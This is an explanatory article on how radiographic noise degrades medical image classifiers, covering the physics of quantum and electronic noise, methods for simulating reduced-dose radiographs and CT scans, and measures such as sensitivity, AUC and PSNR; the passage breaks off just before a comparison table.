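# How image noise degrades diagnostic image classifiers, and how the degradation is measured

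## Image noise, diagnostic classifiers and their scores

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that takes a medical image, such as a chest radiograph, and returns a score for the presence of a disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands of images already labeled with a diagnosis. Image noise is random variation in brightness unrelated to the patient's anatomy. Every radiograph contains some noise, and the amount depends on the radiation dose, the equipment and the patient's build. The images a classifier is used on may have a different range of noise from those it was trained on, so researchers test how far its performance falls as noise increases.

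Studies differ a great deal on how much noise degrades diagnostic classifiers. Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a 75% cut in radiation dose and found that fourteen chest-radiograph classifiers separated diseased from healthy patients almost as well as before. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports large drops in performance on some diagnostic tasks. Comparing such findings requires some physics and statistics, because "noise" refers to more than one process and "performance" to several measures that can disagree.

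### How a digital radiograph forms

An X-ray tube sends photons, the smallest units of radiation, through the patient. Tissue attenuates the beam by absorbing some photons and scattering others. If N₀ photons enter tissue of thickness x along a line, the expected number that get through is N₀e^(−μx), where μ is larger for tissue that attenuates more strongly. Bone removes more photons than air-filled lung does, and the radiograph records how many remain at each point.

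*X-ray Imaging* (2018), a chapter in a textbook edited by Andreas Maier and colleagues, describes the flat-panel detectors that now record most of these maps. In the common design, a layer of caesium iodide turns each absorbed X-ray photon into a flash of light. A photodiode behind each pixel turns the light into electric charge, a capacitor stores the charge, and a transistor releases it, row by row, to an amplifier and a digitiser. Pixels are typically 100 to 150 micrometres wide. According to *Diagnostic Radiology Physics*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's handbook for medical physicists, one photon of typical diagnostic energy produces roughly 1,000 electrons of charge.

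The raw numbers are unsuitable for viewing, so software first evens out differences in sensitivity between pixels. It then has to enhance contrast, because a digital detector records such a wide range of intensities that the untreated picture looks flat, as *Advances in multiscale image processing and its effects on image quality* explains. It also adjusts the overall brightness automatically, which changes how underexposure appears. An underexposed film came out too light, so the mistake was obvious. *From the use of exposure index in quality control testing* points out that in digital radiography, exposure affects the noise in the image and no longer its blackening. An underexposed digital radiograph therefore has normal brightness but more grain.

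### Why fewer photons mean more noise

An X-ray tube emits photons at random, and whether each one passes through the patient is also random. The number that reaches a given pixel therefore varies between exposures even if nothing else changes. This number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of counts of independent random events. If the mean is N, the probability of counting exactly n photons is Nⁿe^(−N)/n!.

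*X-ray Imaging* shows that the photon count remains Poisson from the tube to the detector. The tube emits a Poisson number of photons with mean N₀. Each photon independently passes through the patient with probability p = e^(−μx). The number of successes in a Poisson number of such yes-or-no trials is also Poisson, so the number of photons that get through is Poisson with mean N₀p. Absorption in the detector is another such trial, so the number of photons absorbed there is also Poisson.

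A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. A pixel with a mean count of N thus has a variance of N and a standard deviation of √N. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the mean signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so

SNR = N / √N = √N.

Physicists call this variation quantum noise. With 1,000 photons per pixel, the standard deviation is √1,000, or about 31.6 photons, which is 3.2% of the signal and gives an SNR of 31.6. With a quarter as many photons, 250 per pixel, the standard deviation is about 15.8, which is 6.3% of the signal, and the SNR halves to 15.8. The noise falls by half but the signal falls by three quarters, so when the software multiplies the image by four to restore its brightness, the noise is twice as strong as in the 1,000-photon image.

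If a small lesion removes 5% of the photons that would otherwise reach the pixels behind it, then at 1,000 photons per pixel it lowers the count by 50, about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. At 250 photons per pixel the drop is 12.5, about 0.8 standard deviations, which chance fluctuations easily hide in any single pixel. A lesion that covers many pixels is easier to find because the fluctuations partly cancel over its area.

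The same relationship between photon count and noise applies within one image, so quantum noise is not uniform across it. Fewer photons emerge from behind bone than from behind lung, which is why, as the IAEA notes, highly attenuating structures look noisier. *Toward a priori noise characterization for real-time edge-aware denoising in fluoroscopic devices* shows that, because the grey level in the raw data is proportional to the photon count, its variance rises in proportion to its mean.

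### Electronic noise

The detector's own circuits add a second kind of random variation, electronic noise, which is present even when no X-rays arrive. Engineers usually model it as Gaussian (bell-shaped) and independent of the signal. *Characterizing Emerging Detector Materials for Low‐Dose X‐Ray Imaging* gives the sum of the two: the total variance is a photon term that grows in proportion to dose plus a constant detector term. If E is the electronic noise, expressed as an equivalent number of photons, then

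SNR = N / √(N + E²).

The IAEA puts electronic noise at several thousand electrons per pixel, compared with a signal of about 1,000 electrons per X-ray photon. If the noise is 3,000 electrons, it equals the signal from about 3 photons, so E is about 3. Electronic noise then lowers the SNR only from 31.6 to 31.5 at 1,000 photons per pixel, but from 3.2 to 2.3 at 10 photons. Electronic noise and photon noise are equal at 9 photons per pixel.

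*Comparing energy-integrating detector and photon-counting detector-based breast cone beam CTs* cites a measurement on a real caesium-iodide panel, whose electronic noise equals its quantum noise at an exposure of 0.2 microroentgen, or about 1.8 nanogray. The IAEA gives a figure of 30 to 55 nanogray for a single pulse of fluoroscopy (live X-ray video, which uses far less radiation per image than an ordinary radiograph). These figures again show that electronic noise matters little in a well-exposed radiograph but becomes a problem at very low exposures and in the parts of the image behind the densest tissue.

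Classifiers can respond differently to quantum noise and electronic noise, so a result for one is poor evidence about the other. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* found that telling pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) from atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) was especially sensitive to quantum noise, while a task involving oedema (fluid in the lungs) was harmed more by electronic noise.

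### Faults that are not noise

*Optimisation in general radiography* breaks image quality down into contrast, sharpness and noise. Poor contrast or sharpness is easily mistaken for noise. *X-ray Imaging* offers a practical way to tell noise from an artefact, which is to repeat the exposure with the same object and settings. The artefact stays the same while the noise changes, so averaging four exposures doubles the SNR but doesn't remove the artefact.

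Blur is a loss of sharpness caused by the finite size of the X-ray source, light spreading sideways inside the detector, and patient movement. Movement doesn't fit the repeat test well, since a patient may move differently each time, but it smears real edges, and averaging several exposures would make the smearing worse. Image compression discards fine detail to save storage space. It follows a fixed rule, so the same file always loses the same detail.

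Label noise and adversarial perturbations are different problems from image noise. In machine learning, "label noise" means that some training images have the wrong diagnosis attached, though the images themselves may be perfect. Erenstein and colleagues guarded against this by leaving out labels marked as uncertain, about 2% of cases. An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of small pixel changes computed to make a particular classifier fail. It can be too faint to see and still reverse the output, because every pixel change pushes the score in the same direction, whereas the effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel. A classifier that withstands random noise may therefore still fail under a deliberate attack.

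### From pixels to a score, and from a score to a call

The classifiers in most of these experiments are convolutional neural networks. These networks slide small numerical filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of where some pattern, such as an edge, occurs. Later layers combine those maps into larger patterns. The last layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it to a score between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that scores move towards 1 for images with the disease and towards 0 for images without it.

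Software usually shrinks the image before the network receives it. Erenstein and colleagues used versions of 254 × 305 and 127 × 152 pixels, although clinical radiographs measure more than 1,024 pixels on a side. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which averages away part of the noise.

To turn a classifier's score into a diagnosis, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold detects more patients who have the disease but also produces more false positives. The right threshold is not necessarily 0.5, and a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of disease. Half the images in Erenstein and colleagues' training sets showed the disease in question. In a clinic where one patient in ten has it, the same score corresponds to a lower probability of disease.

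### Five measures on 1,000 patients

Take an invented group of 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients, and a classifier that, at its chosen threshold, produces these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diseased | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are right, here (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, 80 / 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, 810 / 900, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are diseased, 80 / 170, or 47%. More than half of the flagged cases are healthy, despite the 90% specificity, because healthy cases outnumber diseased ones nine to one.

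Accuracy is the least informative of these scores when disease is uncommon. A program that labeled everyone disease-free would be 90% accurate on this group, one percentage point better than the classifier in the table, but its sensitivity would be zero.

All four numbers depend on the threshold. Suppose the classifier and its scores stay the same, but a lower threshold flags 90 of the diseased and 180 of the healthy. Sensitivity rises to 90%, while specificity falls to 80%, precision to 33% and accuracy to 81%.

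The AUC, or "area under the curve", avoids this dependence. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and many papers call the area AUROC. It equals the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. The 1,000 patients form 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the diseased patient has the higher score in 83,700 of them, the AUC is 0.93. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The table isn't enough to calculate the AUC, because it records only the classifier's calls and not the scores behind them. Nor is a good AUC enough to tell how many patients the classifier will miss at the threshold a hospital has set, and noise can affect the AUC and the number of missed patients differently.

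### How noise changes after training

Hospitals and screening programmes have several reasons to give a trained classifier noisier images than it learned from, including the use of portable equipment. *Towards Accurate Point-of-Care Tests for Tuberculosis in Children* reported at least three ultra-portable X-ray systems on the market in 2022, two of which included AI interpretation. In *Early Evaluation of an Ultra-Portable X-ray System for Tuberculosis Active Case Finding*, radiologists gave such a system's images a mean quality rating of 3.71, against 3.99 for the reference machine, while the AI software's abnormality scores did not differ significantly. This is mildly reassuring about one device and one program, but the ratings covered overall image quality, so they don't measure how much noisier the portable images were.

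Exposure errors are another reason, and digital processing makes them easy to miss. Manufacturers therefore give operators an exposure index, a number that indicates how much radiation reached the detector. *Contemporary research in digital radiography* explains that the international standard bases this index on the median exposure in the relevant part of the image. A classifier that receives only the pixels cannot use the index to detect exposure errors.

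Hospitals also lower the dose on purpose, since X-rays carry a small risk of cancer. Film limited them to a narrow range of exposures. Digital detectors removed that limit, and according to *Dose reduction in digital radiography based on the significance of marginal contrast* it is no longer obvious how much exposure an acceptable image needs. If nothing else about the exposure changes, a 75% dose cut is the drop from 1,000 photons per pixel to 250.

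Researchers generally study how noise affects a classifier by adding simulated noise to existing radiographs. X-raying the same patients at several doses would be more direct, but Erenstein and colleagues observe that the radiation risk makes this unethical.

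## How noise is added to a radiograph

The simplest way to make a radiograph noisier is to add an independent random number to every pixel. The most physically realistic methods simulate the image that the same detector would have recorded at a lower dose, which requires raw data and measurements of the detector. The choice of method affects how strong the noise is in each part of the image and how coarse its grain is, and a classifier can respond to both.

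### Gaussian noise

Software first rescales the image so that brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If I is a pixel's original brightness, its noisy value is

E = I + ε,

where ε is a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each pixel gets its own draw, and σ is the same across the image. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* uses this formula for electronic noise. The likeness is loose, since real electronic noise enters in the detector, before any processing, and σ here is a fraction of the display range and not a number of electrons.

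Some of the sums fall below 0 or above 1, which an image file cannot store, so the software clips them to black or white. Clipping changes the average brightness as well as the grain. With σ = 0.1 the effect is small, and the average of a dark pixel at 0.1 rises only to 0.108. With σ = 1, the highest level in that study, 46% of the draws for the same pixel end at pure black and 18% at pure white, and its average rises to 0.35. The average of a bright pixel at 0.9 falls to 0.65. The difference between the two pixels shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3, so such images test a classifier on a severe loss of contrast as well as on noise. The study chose its highest levels to push networks to failure and acknowledges that they visibly saturate the image.

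### Poisson resampling

Quantum noise depends on the signal, so a single σ cannot imitate it. The usual substitute treats brightness as the share of photons that got through the patient. The researcher picks a number N, the photon count at full brightness, draws a count from a Poisson distribution with mean I·N, and divides by N to return to the original scale:

Q = Poisson(I·N) / N.

The average of Q is I, so the brightness stays the same on average. The count has variance I·N, and dividing the count by N divides its variance by N², which leaves a variance of I/N. For a mid-grey pixel (I = 0.5) and N = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.022, or 5.7 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Cutting N to 250 doubles the standard deviation. Clipping still occurs at the bright end, and at N = 10 it lowers the average of a pure white pixel from 1 to about 0.87.

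N is a setting and does not measure how many photons formed the original image. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* acknowledges that its constants are heuristic rather than physically measured. For this reason, and because the original radiograph already contains noise, resampling with N = 250 does not produce the image that a quarter of the patient's dose would have given.

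### Cutting the dose to a quarter

Suppose that pixel values are photon counts, with a mean of 1,000 and therefore a variance of 1,000. To simulate a quarter of the dose, the simulation multiplies every pixel by 0.25. The mean falls to 250. The standard deviation also falls to a quarter, from 31.6 to 7.9, so the variance falls to a sixteenth, 62.5. A real exposure with a mean of 250 photons would have a variance of 250, so the simulation must add noise with a variance of 187.5.

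For any dose fraction a, the scaled image has variance a²N and the real low-dose image has variance aN, so

variance to add = aN − a²N = a(1 − a)N.

Drawing a fresh Poisson count from each scaled pixel adds too much noise, because the scaled pixel still contains noise from the original exposure. Suppose the simulated dose is a quarter of the original, and a pixel with an expected count of 1,000 photons happened to record 1,040. The new count then varies around 260 instead of 250. Across many such pixels, the fresh draws contribute a variance of 250 and the original fluctuations another 62.5, for a total of 312.5. The SNR is 250 / √312.5, or 14.1, which is what a real exposure of 200 photons would give, so the simulated image has the noise of a fifth of the original dose instead of a quarter.

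For an intended fraction a of the original dose, the shortcut produces the noise of a fraction a/(1 + a). An image meant to simulate half the dose has the noise of a third, while one meant to simulate a tenth has the noise of an eleventh. The error is therefore largest for the modest dose cuts that hospitals are likely to make.

If the detector counted individual photons, the software could simulate the lower dose exactly by keeping each recorded photon with probability 0.25 and discarding the rest. Photons already undergo this kind of yes-or-no trial in the patient, so the resulting count would be Poisson with a mean of 250. Most detectors record only the total energy that arrives, so the software has no individual photons to discard. Some scanning systems allow a similar method. *Low-Dose Simulation for Grating-Based X-Ray Dark-Field Radiography* (2025) tested it in dark-field radiography,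 which makes an image from X-rays that tissue scatters through very small angles. The software keeps only the data that a narrower beam would have produced during the scan. These data contain real noise, so the method needs no noise model. On a chest phantom (an object that imitates the body), the average dark-field signal differed by 5% to 10% from that in images actually taken at a lower tube current, a difference too small to see at the usual display settings.

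Electronic noise complicates the sum. A real detector adds the same amount at any dose, but scaling the image shrinks it along with everything else. If the electronic noise has variance E², in photon units, the simulation must add

a(1 − a)N + (1 − a²)E².

With E = 3, as in the earlier example, the electronic term is 8.4, which is negligible beside the quantum term of 187.5. Behind the spine, where perhaps 40 photons reach a pixel, the quantum term is only 7.5, so the electronic term is larger. A simulation that leaves out the electronic term makes the densest parts of the chest look too clean.

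### Getting the grain right

Noise with the right variance has the right strength but may still have the wrong texture. In a caesium-iodide panel, the light from one X-ray photon spreads into neighbouring pixels, so those pixels fluctuate together and the noise looks blotchy. Physicists describe this texture with the noise power spectrum (NPS). A Fourier transform splits an image of pure noise into waves, from coarse to fine, and the NPS gives the variance at each spatial frequency. Drawing the noise independently for each pixel produces "white" noise, which has the same variance at every frequency.

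The total variance of the noise is the sum over its whole spectrum, so two noise patterns can have the same standard deviation but very different spectra. For example, two patterns could both have a standard deviation of 10, with every pixel varying independently in one (white noise) and all the pixels in each 4 × 4 block varying together in the other. If software shrinks the image by a factor of four in each direction, averaging each block of 16 pixels into one, the white noise falls to 2.5 while the blocky noise stays at 10. Real noise lies between these extremes. Since software usually shrinks radiographs before a classifier reads them, adding white noise with the correct standard deviation can make the test too easy.

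Veldkamp, Kroft and colleagues (2009), in *A Technique for Simulating the Effect of Dose Reduction on Image Quality*, matched the standard deviation of the noise on a chest unit that scans the patient with a narrow beam. They scaled the raw pixel values, added a random number to each, and ran the standard image processing. The noise came within 5% of that in real low-dose phantom images. Its spectrum was slightly too high at fine detail and slightly too low at coarse detail, as one would expect when independent draws replace correlated noise. Using a model observer, a program that estimates how detectable a lesion is, they found simulated lesions slightly harder to detect in the simulated low-dose images than in the real ones.

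Veldkamp and colleagues considered this acceptable for practical work. Borges, de Oliveira and colleagues (2016), in *Method for simulating dose reduction in digital mammography using the Anscombe transformation*, call the clinical use of the approach questionable, because the standard deviation is a poor way to compare images with different spectra. The discrepancies were small on the unit that Veldkamp and colleagues tested, but they would be larger on a detector that spreads light more widely, so the result doesn't justify using the shortcut on every detector.

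The alternative is to shape the noise. Saunders and Samei (2003), in *A method for modifying the image quality parameters of digital radiographic images*, start with white noise and filter it until it has the NPS of the detector they want to imitate. If w is an image of white noise and F is the Fourier transform, then, apart from a constant,

shaped noise = F⁻¹{ √NPS × F{w} }.

The square root appears because power is the square of a wave's amplitude. The software blurs the image to match the detector's sharpness before adding the noise, and it adjusts the strength of the noise region by region to match the local attenuation. The NPS of the finished images was within 2% of the one that Saunders and Samei had specified. However, they started with an ideal image without noise, and Borges and colleagues point out that no such image of a patient exists. The method also treats noise as the same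 in every direction, which it is not in mammography.

Bath, Hakansson and colleagues (2005), in *Method of simulating dose reduction for digital radiographic systems*, start from an ordinary clinical image and allow for the noise it already has. Moore (2011), in *Optimisation of Computed Radiography Chest Imaging Utilising a Novel Simulation Technique*, gives their formula. At every spatial frequency,

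NPS to add = NPS at the low dose − a² × NPS at the original dose.

This is the same subtraction as 250 − 1,000/16 = 187.5, done at each frequency. The two spectra come from exposing the detector to a uniform beam, once at each dose.

Noise from a uniform exposure has the same average strength everywhere, while the noise in a radiograph varies with the anatomy. Moore corrects for this by multiplying the noise at each pixel by the square root of the ratio of the local signal to the average signal, so a pixel with a quarter of the average signal has its noise halved. The square root is valid only where quantum noise dominates. Moore's application was simpler than the original method because it used artificial chest radiographs computed from CT scans, which had no detector noise to subtract.

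Bath and colleagues tested their method on computed radiography, an older system in which a laser reads the image from a removable plate. The noise it added was much like the noise in real low-dose images.

### Detectors that do worse at low dose

Detective quantum efficiency (DQE) is the share of the incoming squared signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) that a detector preserves. If DQE stays constant, halving the dose halves the squared SNR of the image. Borges and colleagues note that the method of Bath and colleagues depends on DQE being roughly constant over the range of doses simulated, while Moore describes the relevant range as the doses within one image.

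Electronic noise is one reason the assumption can fail. Ignoring other losses, a detector that receives N photons and has electronic noise E preserves a share N/(N + E²) of the squared SNR. With E = 3, the share is close enough to constant between 1,000 photons (99%) and 250 (97%). Behind the spine, a drop from 40 photons to 10 lowers the share from 82% to 53%.

Chest tomosynthesis combines many radiographs, taken from slightly different angles, into sections through the chest, so each exposure is very small. AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group drives down dose in chest tomosynthesis* reports data implying that detective quantum efficiency (DQE) fell by 5% at 70% of the usual dose, by 20% at 32%, and by 60% at 12%. At the lowest dose, the noise matched what would be expected from a 95% dose cut, although the actual cut was 88%. DQE also fell faster for fine detail, which changed the texture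 of the noise.

Svalkvist and Bath adapted the earlier method to deal with this. Söderman, Johnsson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Radiation Dose Level on Accuracy and Precision*, used the adapted version on chest tomosynthesis and described its steps:

1. Expose the detector to a uniform beam at several doses. For each dose, measure the NPS and the relationship between pixel value and variance.
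2. Scale the raw clinical image down to the lower dose.
3. Find the two uniform exposures whose average pixel values come closest to the original image and to the scaled one.
4. Create white Gaussian noise and filter it with frequency components calculated from the two NPS measurements, correcting for any difference in DQE between these exposures and the clinical images.
5. Adjust the noise for differences in DQE within the image and add it to the scaled image.

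Söderman and colleagues added noise to all 60 exposures in each examination, to simulate 50% and 32% of the original dose, before combining the exposures into sections, so the noise went through the same reconstruction as the anatomy.

### Adding noise on a square-root scale

The method still leaves out differences between individual detector elements. The software evens out their sensitivity by multiplying pixels by different factors (flat-field correction), which makes the noise uneven. Borges and colleagues measured the ratio of variance to mean on a mammography unit and found values from 0.1 to 0.3, depending on position in the field. The ratio for photon counts would be 1 everywhere, so Poisson resampling that treated these pixel values as photon counts would give about three to ten times the correct variance.

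There is a further difficulty. The strength of quantum noise depends on the signal without noise, and a clinical image provides only the noisy version. Borges and colleagues avoid having to estimate the clean signal by adding the noise on a different scale. The Anscombe transformation replaces each value g with

A(g) = 2√(g + 3/8).

On this scale, Poisson noise has a standard deviation of about 1 whatever the signal. For example, A rises by about 1 when the signal increases by one standard deviation, whether from 1,000 photons to 1,031.6 or from 250 to 265.8. The software can therefore add noise of one strength to the whole transformed image, and the inverse transformation then makes that noise stronger where the signal is higher. In a test on an artificial image with average signals of 60,000, 30,000 and 1,000, the standard deviations were 245.4, 173.0 and 31.6, compared with the 245.0,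 173.2 and 31.6 that Poisson statistics predict.

A real mammogram needs more preparation. Detectors add a constant offset to every pixel, so Borges and colleagues subtract it before scaling the image to the lower dose. They measured an offset of 44 on their unit, though the manufacturer's figure was 50. They then X-ray a uniform acrylic block at both doses, scale the full-dose image of the block, and calculate the variance around each point in both images. The noise to add at each point has the variance

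σ²(low dose) − σ²(scaled full dose),

which is the subtraction from the photon example again, now done separately for each part of the detector. They multiply a field of Gaussian random numbers by the resulting standard deviations, convert it to the Anscombe scale, and add it to the transformed mammogram. Reversing the transformation and restoring the offset gives the simulated image.

To check the result, they took five exposures of a breast phantom at each of four doses and compared simulated with real images. The average error was under 2.5% for the power spectra and at most 1% for local variance. Errors on images of the uniform block were larger, up to 3.8% for the NPS and 2.9% for local variance. The lowest dose was half the standard one, so these figures don't validate a simulated dose reduction of 75%.

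The detector also made the test easier. It used amorphous selenium, which converts X-rays directly into charge and produces little correlation between pixels. The method starts with independent random numbers, so a close match to the spectrum is unsurprising on such a detector. Borges and colleagues say the method needs testing before being used on caesium-iodide panels, whose noise is significantly correlated. Most general radiography uses these panels.

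A later version, described in *Method for Simulating Dose Reduction in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Borges, Guerrero and colleagues, 2017), deals with much of this by modeling electronic noise separately and including crosstalk between pixels. The error was under 2% for the standard deviation and under 2.5% for the NPS. Six medical physicists compared simulated and real images in 2,160 readings and found no statistically significant difference in noise strength. The same experiment suggested that people notice a change in noise when the exposure changes by about 17%, so the remaining errors were well below what a human reader would see, though a classifier may be sensitive to smaller differences.

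### Why processed images are a poor starting point

The physical methods start from raw data, which the image file's header marks as "for processing". Researchers who study classifiers often have only images processed for display, in which brightness no longer corresponds to photon count because it has been automatically adjusted.

Even before any cosmetic processing, pixel values may not be proportional to exposure. On the computed radiography system that Moore studied, they varied with the logarithm of the absorbed energy, so Moore converted them back to energy before working with the noise. *Development of a computer simulation technique for low-dose chest radiographs* (Murakami and Katsuragawa, 2020) similarly uses a flat panel's measured input-output curve, together with the standard deviation and the noise power spectrum.

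Poisson resampling puts the noise in the wrong places unless pixel values are first converted to photon counts. A chest radiograph normally shows bone as white, so its brightest parts received the fewest photons. Suppose 1,000 photons reach each pixel behind the lung and 100 reach each pixel behind the spine. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of the noise is about 1/√N, so the noise is 3.2 times as strong behind the spine. If the displayed brightness is 0.3 for lung and 0.8 for spine, resampling makes it only 1.6 times as strong. If the greyscale is inverted so that bone is black, the values become 0.7 and 0.2, and the spine gets about half as much noise as the lung. Inverting the image doesn't change the exposure, so a physically correct method would give the same ratio in both cases. Resampling also adds no noise to a pure black pixel, although black areas in the usual display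 received the most photons.

Noise added after a radiograph has been processed may also have the wrong strength. Contrast enhancement strengthens faint differences in brightness, including those due to noise, so noise added afterwards may be too weak. *Quantitative evaluation of a deep learning‐based noise reduction algorithm in digital radiography* notes that various noise-reduction techniques are already in clinical use. A genuine low-dose radiograph would go through them, but noise added to the finished image would not, so it may be too strong. Which error is larger depends on the manufacturer's software and cannot be determined from the finished image.

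A hospital may also change its image processing when it lowers the dose. In *Radiation dose reduction and improvement of image quality in digital chest radiography* (2020), Lee, Lee and colleagues X-rayed 69 patients at the usual dose and again at 60%, 50% or 40% of it. They used conventional processing for the first image and a new noise-reduction algorithm for the second. A simulation that only adds noise would have imitated the lower dose but not the new processing.

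Saving the result with 8 bits also rounds brightness to whole steps, which can remove almost all of the noise if it is very mild. If the noise has a standard deviation of a quarter of a step, about 95% of pixels round back to their original value.

Erenstein and colleagues calibrated noise on a phantom and added it to existing radiographs. They X-rayed a chest phantom at 15 combinations of tube voltage and exposure, measured the mean and standard deviation of the grey values in small windows, and fitted a straight line relating the two for each combination. They used the slope to estimate the noise at a given grey value. To simulate a lower dose, their program divides a radiograph into 20 bands of grey and multiplies each band's mean by the slope for that dose and by random numbers between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the noise by 6 or 9, factors chosen partly by visual inspection, and blurs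 it slightly. After adding the noise to the radiograph, it restores the original range of greys.

This ties the noise to a real detector and gives it a softer grain than independent draws would, so the simulation is more realistic than uncalibrated resampling. Erenstein and colleagues checked the images by eye and with general similarity measures, but they did not compare noise power spectra, a frequency-by-frequency check that the dose simulations in mammography have passed.

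### Adding noise to CT scans

A CT scanner measures X-rays that cross the body at many angles and calculates a cross-section from these measurements, which are called projections and together form a sinogram. For each ray, the total attenuation p is the logarithm of the ratio of photons emitted, I₀, to photons detected.

The simplest realistic method adds noise to the photon counts before the logarithm. Liu, Corino and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics*, give the formula

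p(low dose) = log[ I₀ / (Poisson(I₀e^(−p)) + Gaussian noise) ],

where I₀ is the lower photon number and the Gaussian term represents electronic noise. *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data* (2024) reports that many studies with access to raw high-dose scans add either Poisson noise alone or this combination.

After the logarithm, rays that deliver fewer photons have more noise, because the standard deviation of p is about 1/√N when N photons arrive. At I₀ = 50,000, the low-dose setting in *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Regularized Reconstruction Methods for Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2026), a ray with p = 3 delivers about 2,490 photons and has a standard deviation of 0.020. A ray that crosses both shoulders might have p = 7, which leaves about 46 photons and a standard deviation of 0.148, more than seven times as much. For its electronic-noise experiments,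 the same paper adds Gaussian noise of one strength to the finished sinogram, which gives both rays equal noise.

Reconstruction spreads the error in each ray along that ray's path through the body, so a few very noisy rays can produce streaks across the image. *Noise-Inspired Diffusion Model for Generalizable Low-Dose CT Reconstruction* (2025) explains that the logarithm, interpolation and filtering alter the noise and make it correlated between pixels, so its distribution in the finished image is unknown. Noise added to the projections acquires both the streaks and the correlation during reconstruction, while independent noise added to a finished slice has neither.

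The formula above has the double-counting problem described earlier if p comes from a scan that is already noisy. Liu and colleagues also give an equation by Yu and colleagues that avoids it. If N photons arrived in the original scan, the variance to add to p is

(1 − a)/(aN) × [1 + (1 + a)Nₑ/(aN)],

where Nₑ represents electronic noise. This is the radiograph calculation in logarithmic units. For 1,000 photons, a quarter of the dose and no electronic noise, it gives 0.003, which is the 187.5 from before divided by 250². The full method also allows for the scanner's automatic adjustment of the tube current and for its bowtie filter, a shaped piece of material that weakens the beam towards the edges of the body.

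Yu's method needs raw projections and scanner details that researchers often cannot get, according to Liu and colleagues. One workaround is to calculate an artificial sinogram from the finished image, add noise to it and reconstruct the image. Another is to train a neural network to turn standard-dose images into low-dose ones. Liu and colleagues trained one network on 50 pairs of chest scans from a public dataset. The low-dose scans in these pairs were simulated with Yu's method, so the network could at best reproduce that simulation. They trained another on unpaired scans, including real low-dose ones, which avoids that limit but provides no low-dose image of the same patient for comparison.

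Noise added to finished CT images can still be realistic if it comes from a scan. *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics* (2026) starts with pairs of images, one at full dose and one at a realistically simulated 10% dose. Subtracting one from the other leaves an image of the noise, including its streaks and correlations. The paper then scales this noise image and adds it to the full-dose image to simulate other doses. If quantum noise variance is inversely proportional to dose, the scaling factor for a target dose D, as a fraction of full dose, is √[(1/D − 1)/9], or 0.58 for a quarter of the dose and 3.3 for 1%. Simulating a 1% dose therefore requires amplifying noise from a dose ten times higher. Electronic noise grows faster than this rule allows, and the paper warns that the method probably underestimates it at ultra-low doses.

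## Putting noise levels from different studies on one scale

Researchers usually number the noise levels in an experiment, but each team chooses its own scale. Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, tested a classifier that detects fractures in a small wrist bone. Their level 5 Gaussian noise has a standard deviation (SD) of 5 grey steps out of 255. On the electronic-noise scale in *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, level 5 would have an SD of half the grey range, about 25 times as much. *SwordBench* (2026) omits level 5 of ImageNet-C, a widely used collection of deliberately degraded photographs, because the damage at that level often hides the object in the photograph.

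Verbal labels for noise levels are also inconsistent. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) sets "mild", "moderate" and "strong" Gaussian noise at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, values chosen so that the damage looked comparable to that from other kinds of degradation. If these are fractions of the grey range, the "mild" noise is over four times as strong as the strongest noise in the wrist study.

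Even within one study, corruptions with the same severity level can do different amounts of damage. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) used image-similarity measures to set the levels of six simulated sensor and transmission faults before testing any network on them. At level 5, these faults were still often harsher than level-5 standard corruptions such as fog or motion blur.

### PSNR

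The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares an altered image with its original, pixel by pixel. The software squares the difference at each pixel and averages the squares to get the mean squared error (MSE). Then

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an 8-bit image. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. Doubling the SD of the noise lowers PSNR by 6 dB, and multiplying it by ten lowers PSNR by 20 dB.

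Gaussian noise with mean 0 has an MSE of σ². If σ is a fraction of the full grey range, then before clipping

PSNR = 20·log₁₀(1/σ).

An SD of 1 grey step should therefore give 48.1 dB, but Lin and colleagues measured 47.8 dB. Rounding explains the gap, because storing the noisy pixels as whole grey steps adds 1/12 to the variance, which lowers the expected value to 47.8 dB.

Poisson noise depends on brightness, so converting it to PSNR requires a reference grey level. At mid-grey, the SD of 5.7 grey steps calculated earlier for 1,000 photons corresponds to a PSNR of 33 dB. A darker image would have a higher PSNR at the same photon setting.

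The table puts five sets of noise levels on this scale. They include the noise added to chest radiographs in *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026), with σ again taken as a fraction of the grey range. All values are calculated before rounding and clipping, and the quantum noise values are for mid-grey.

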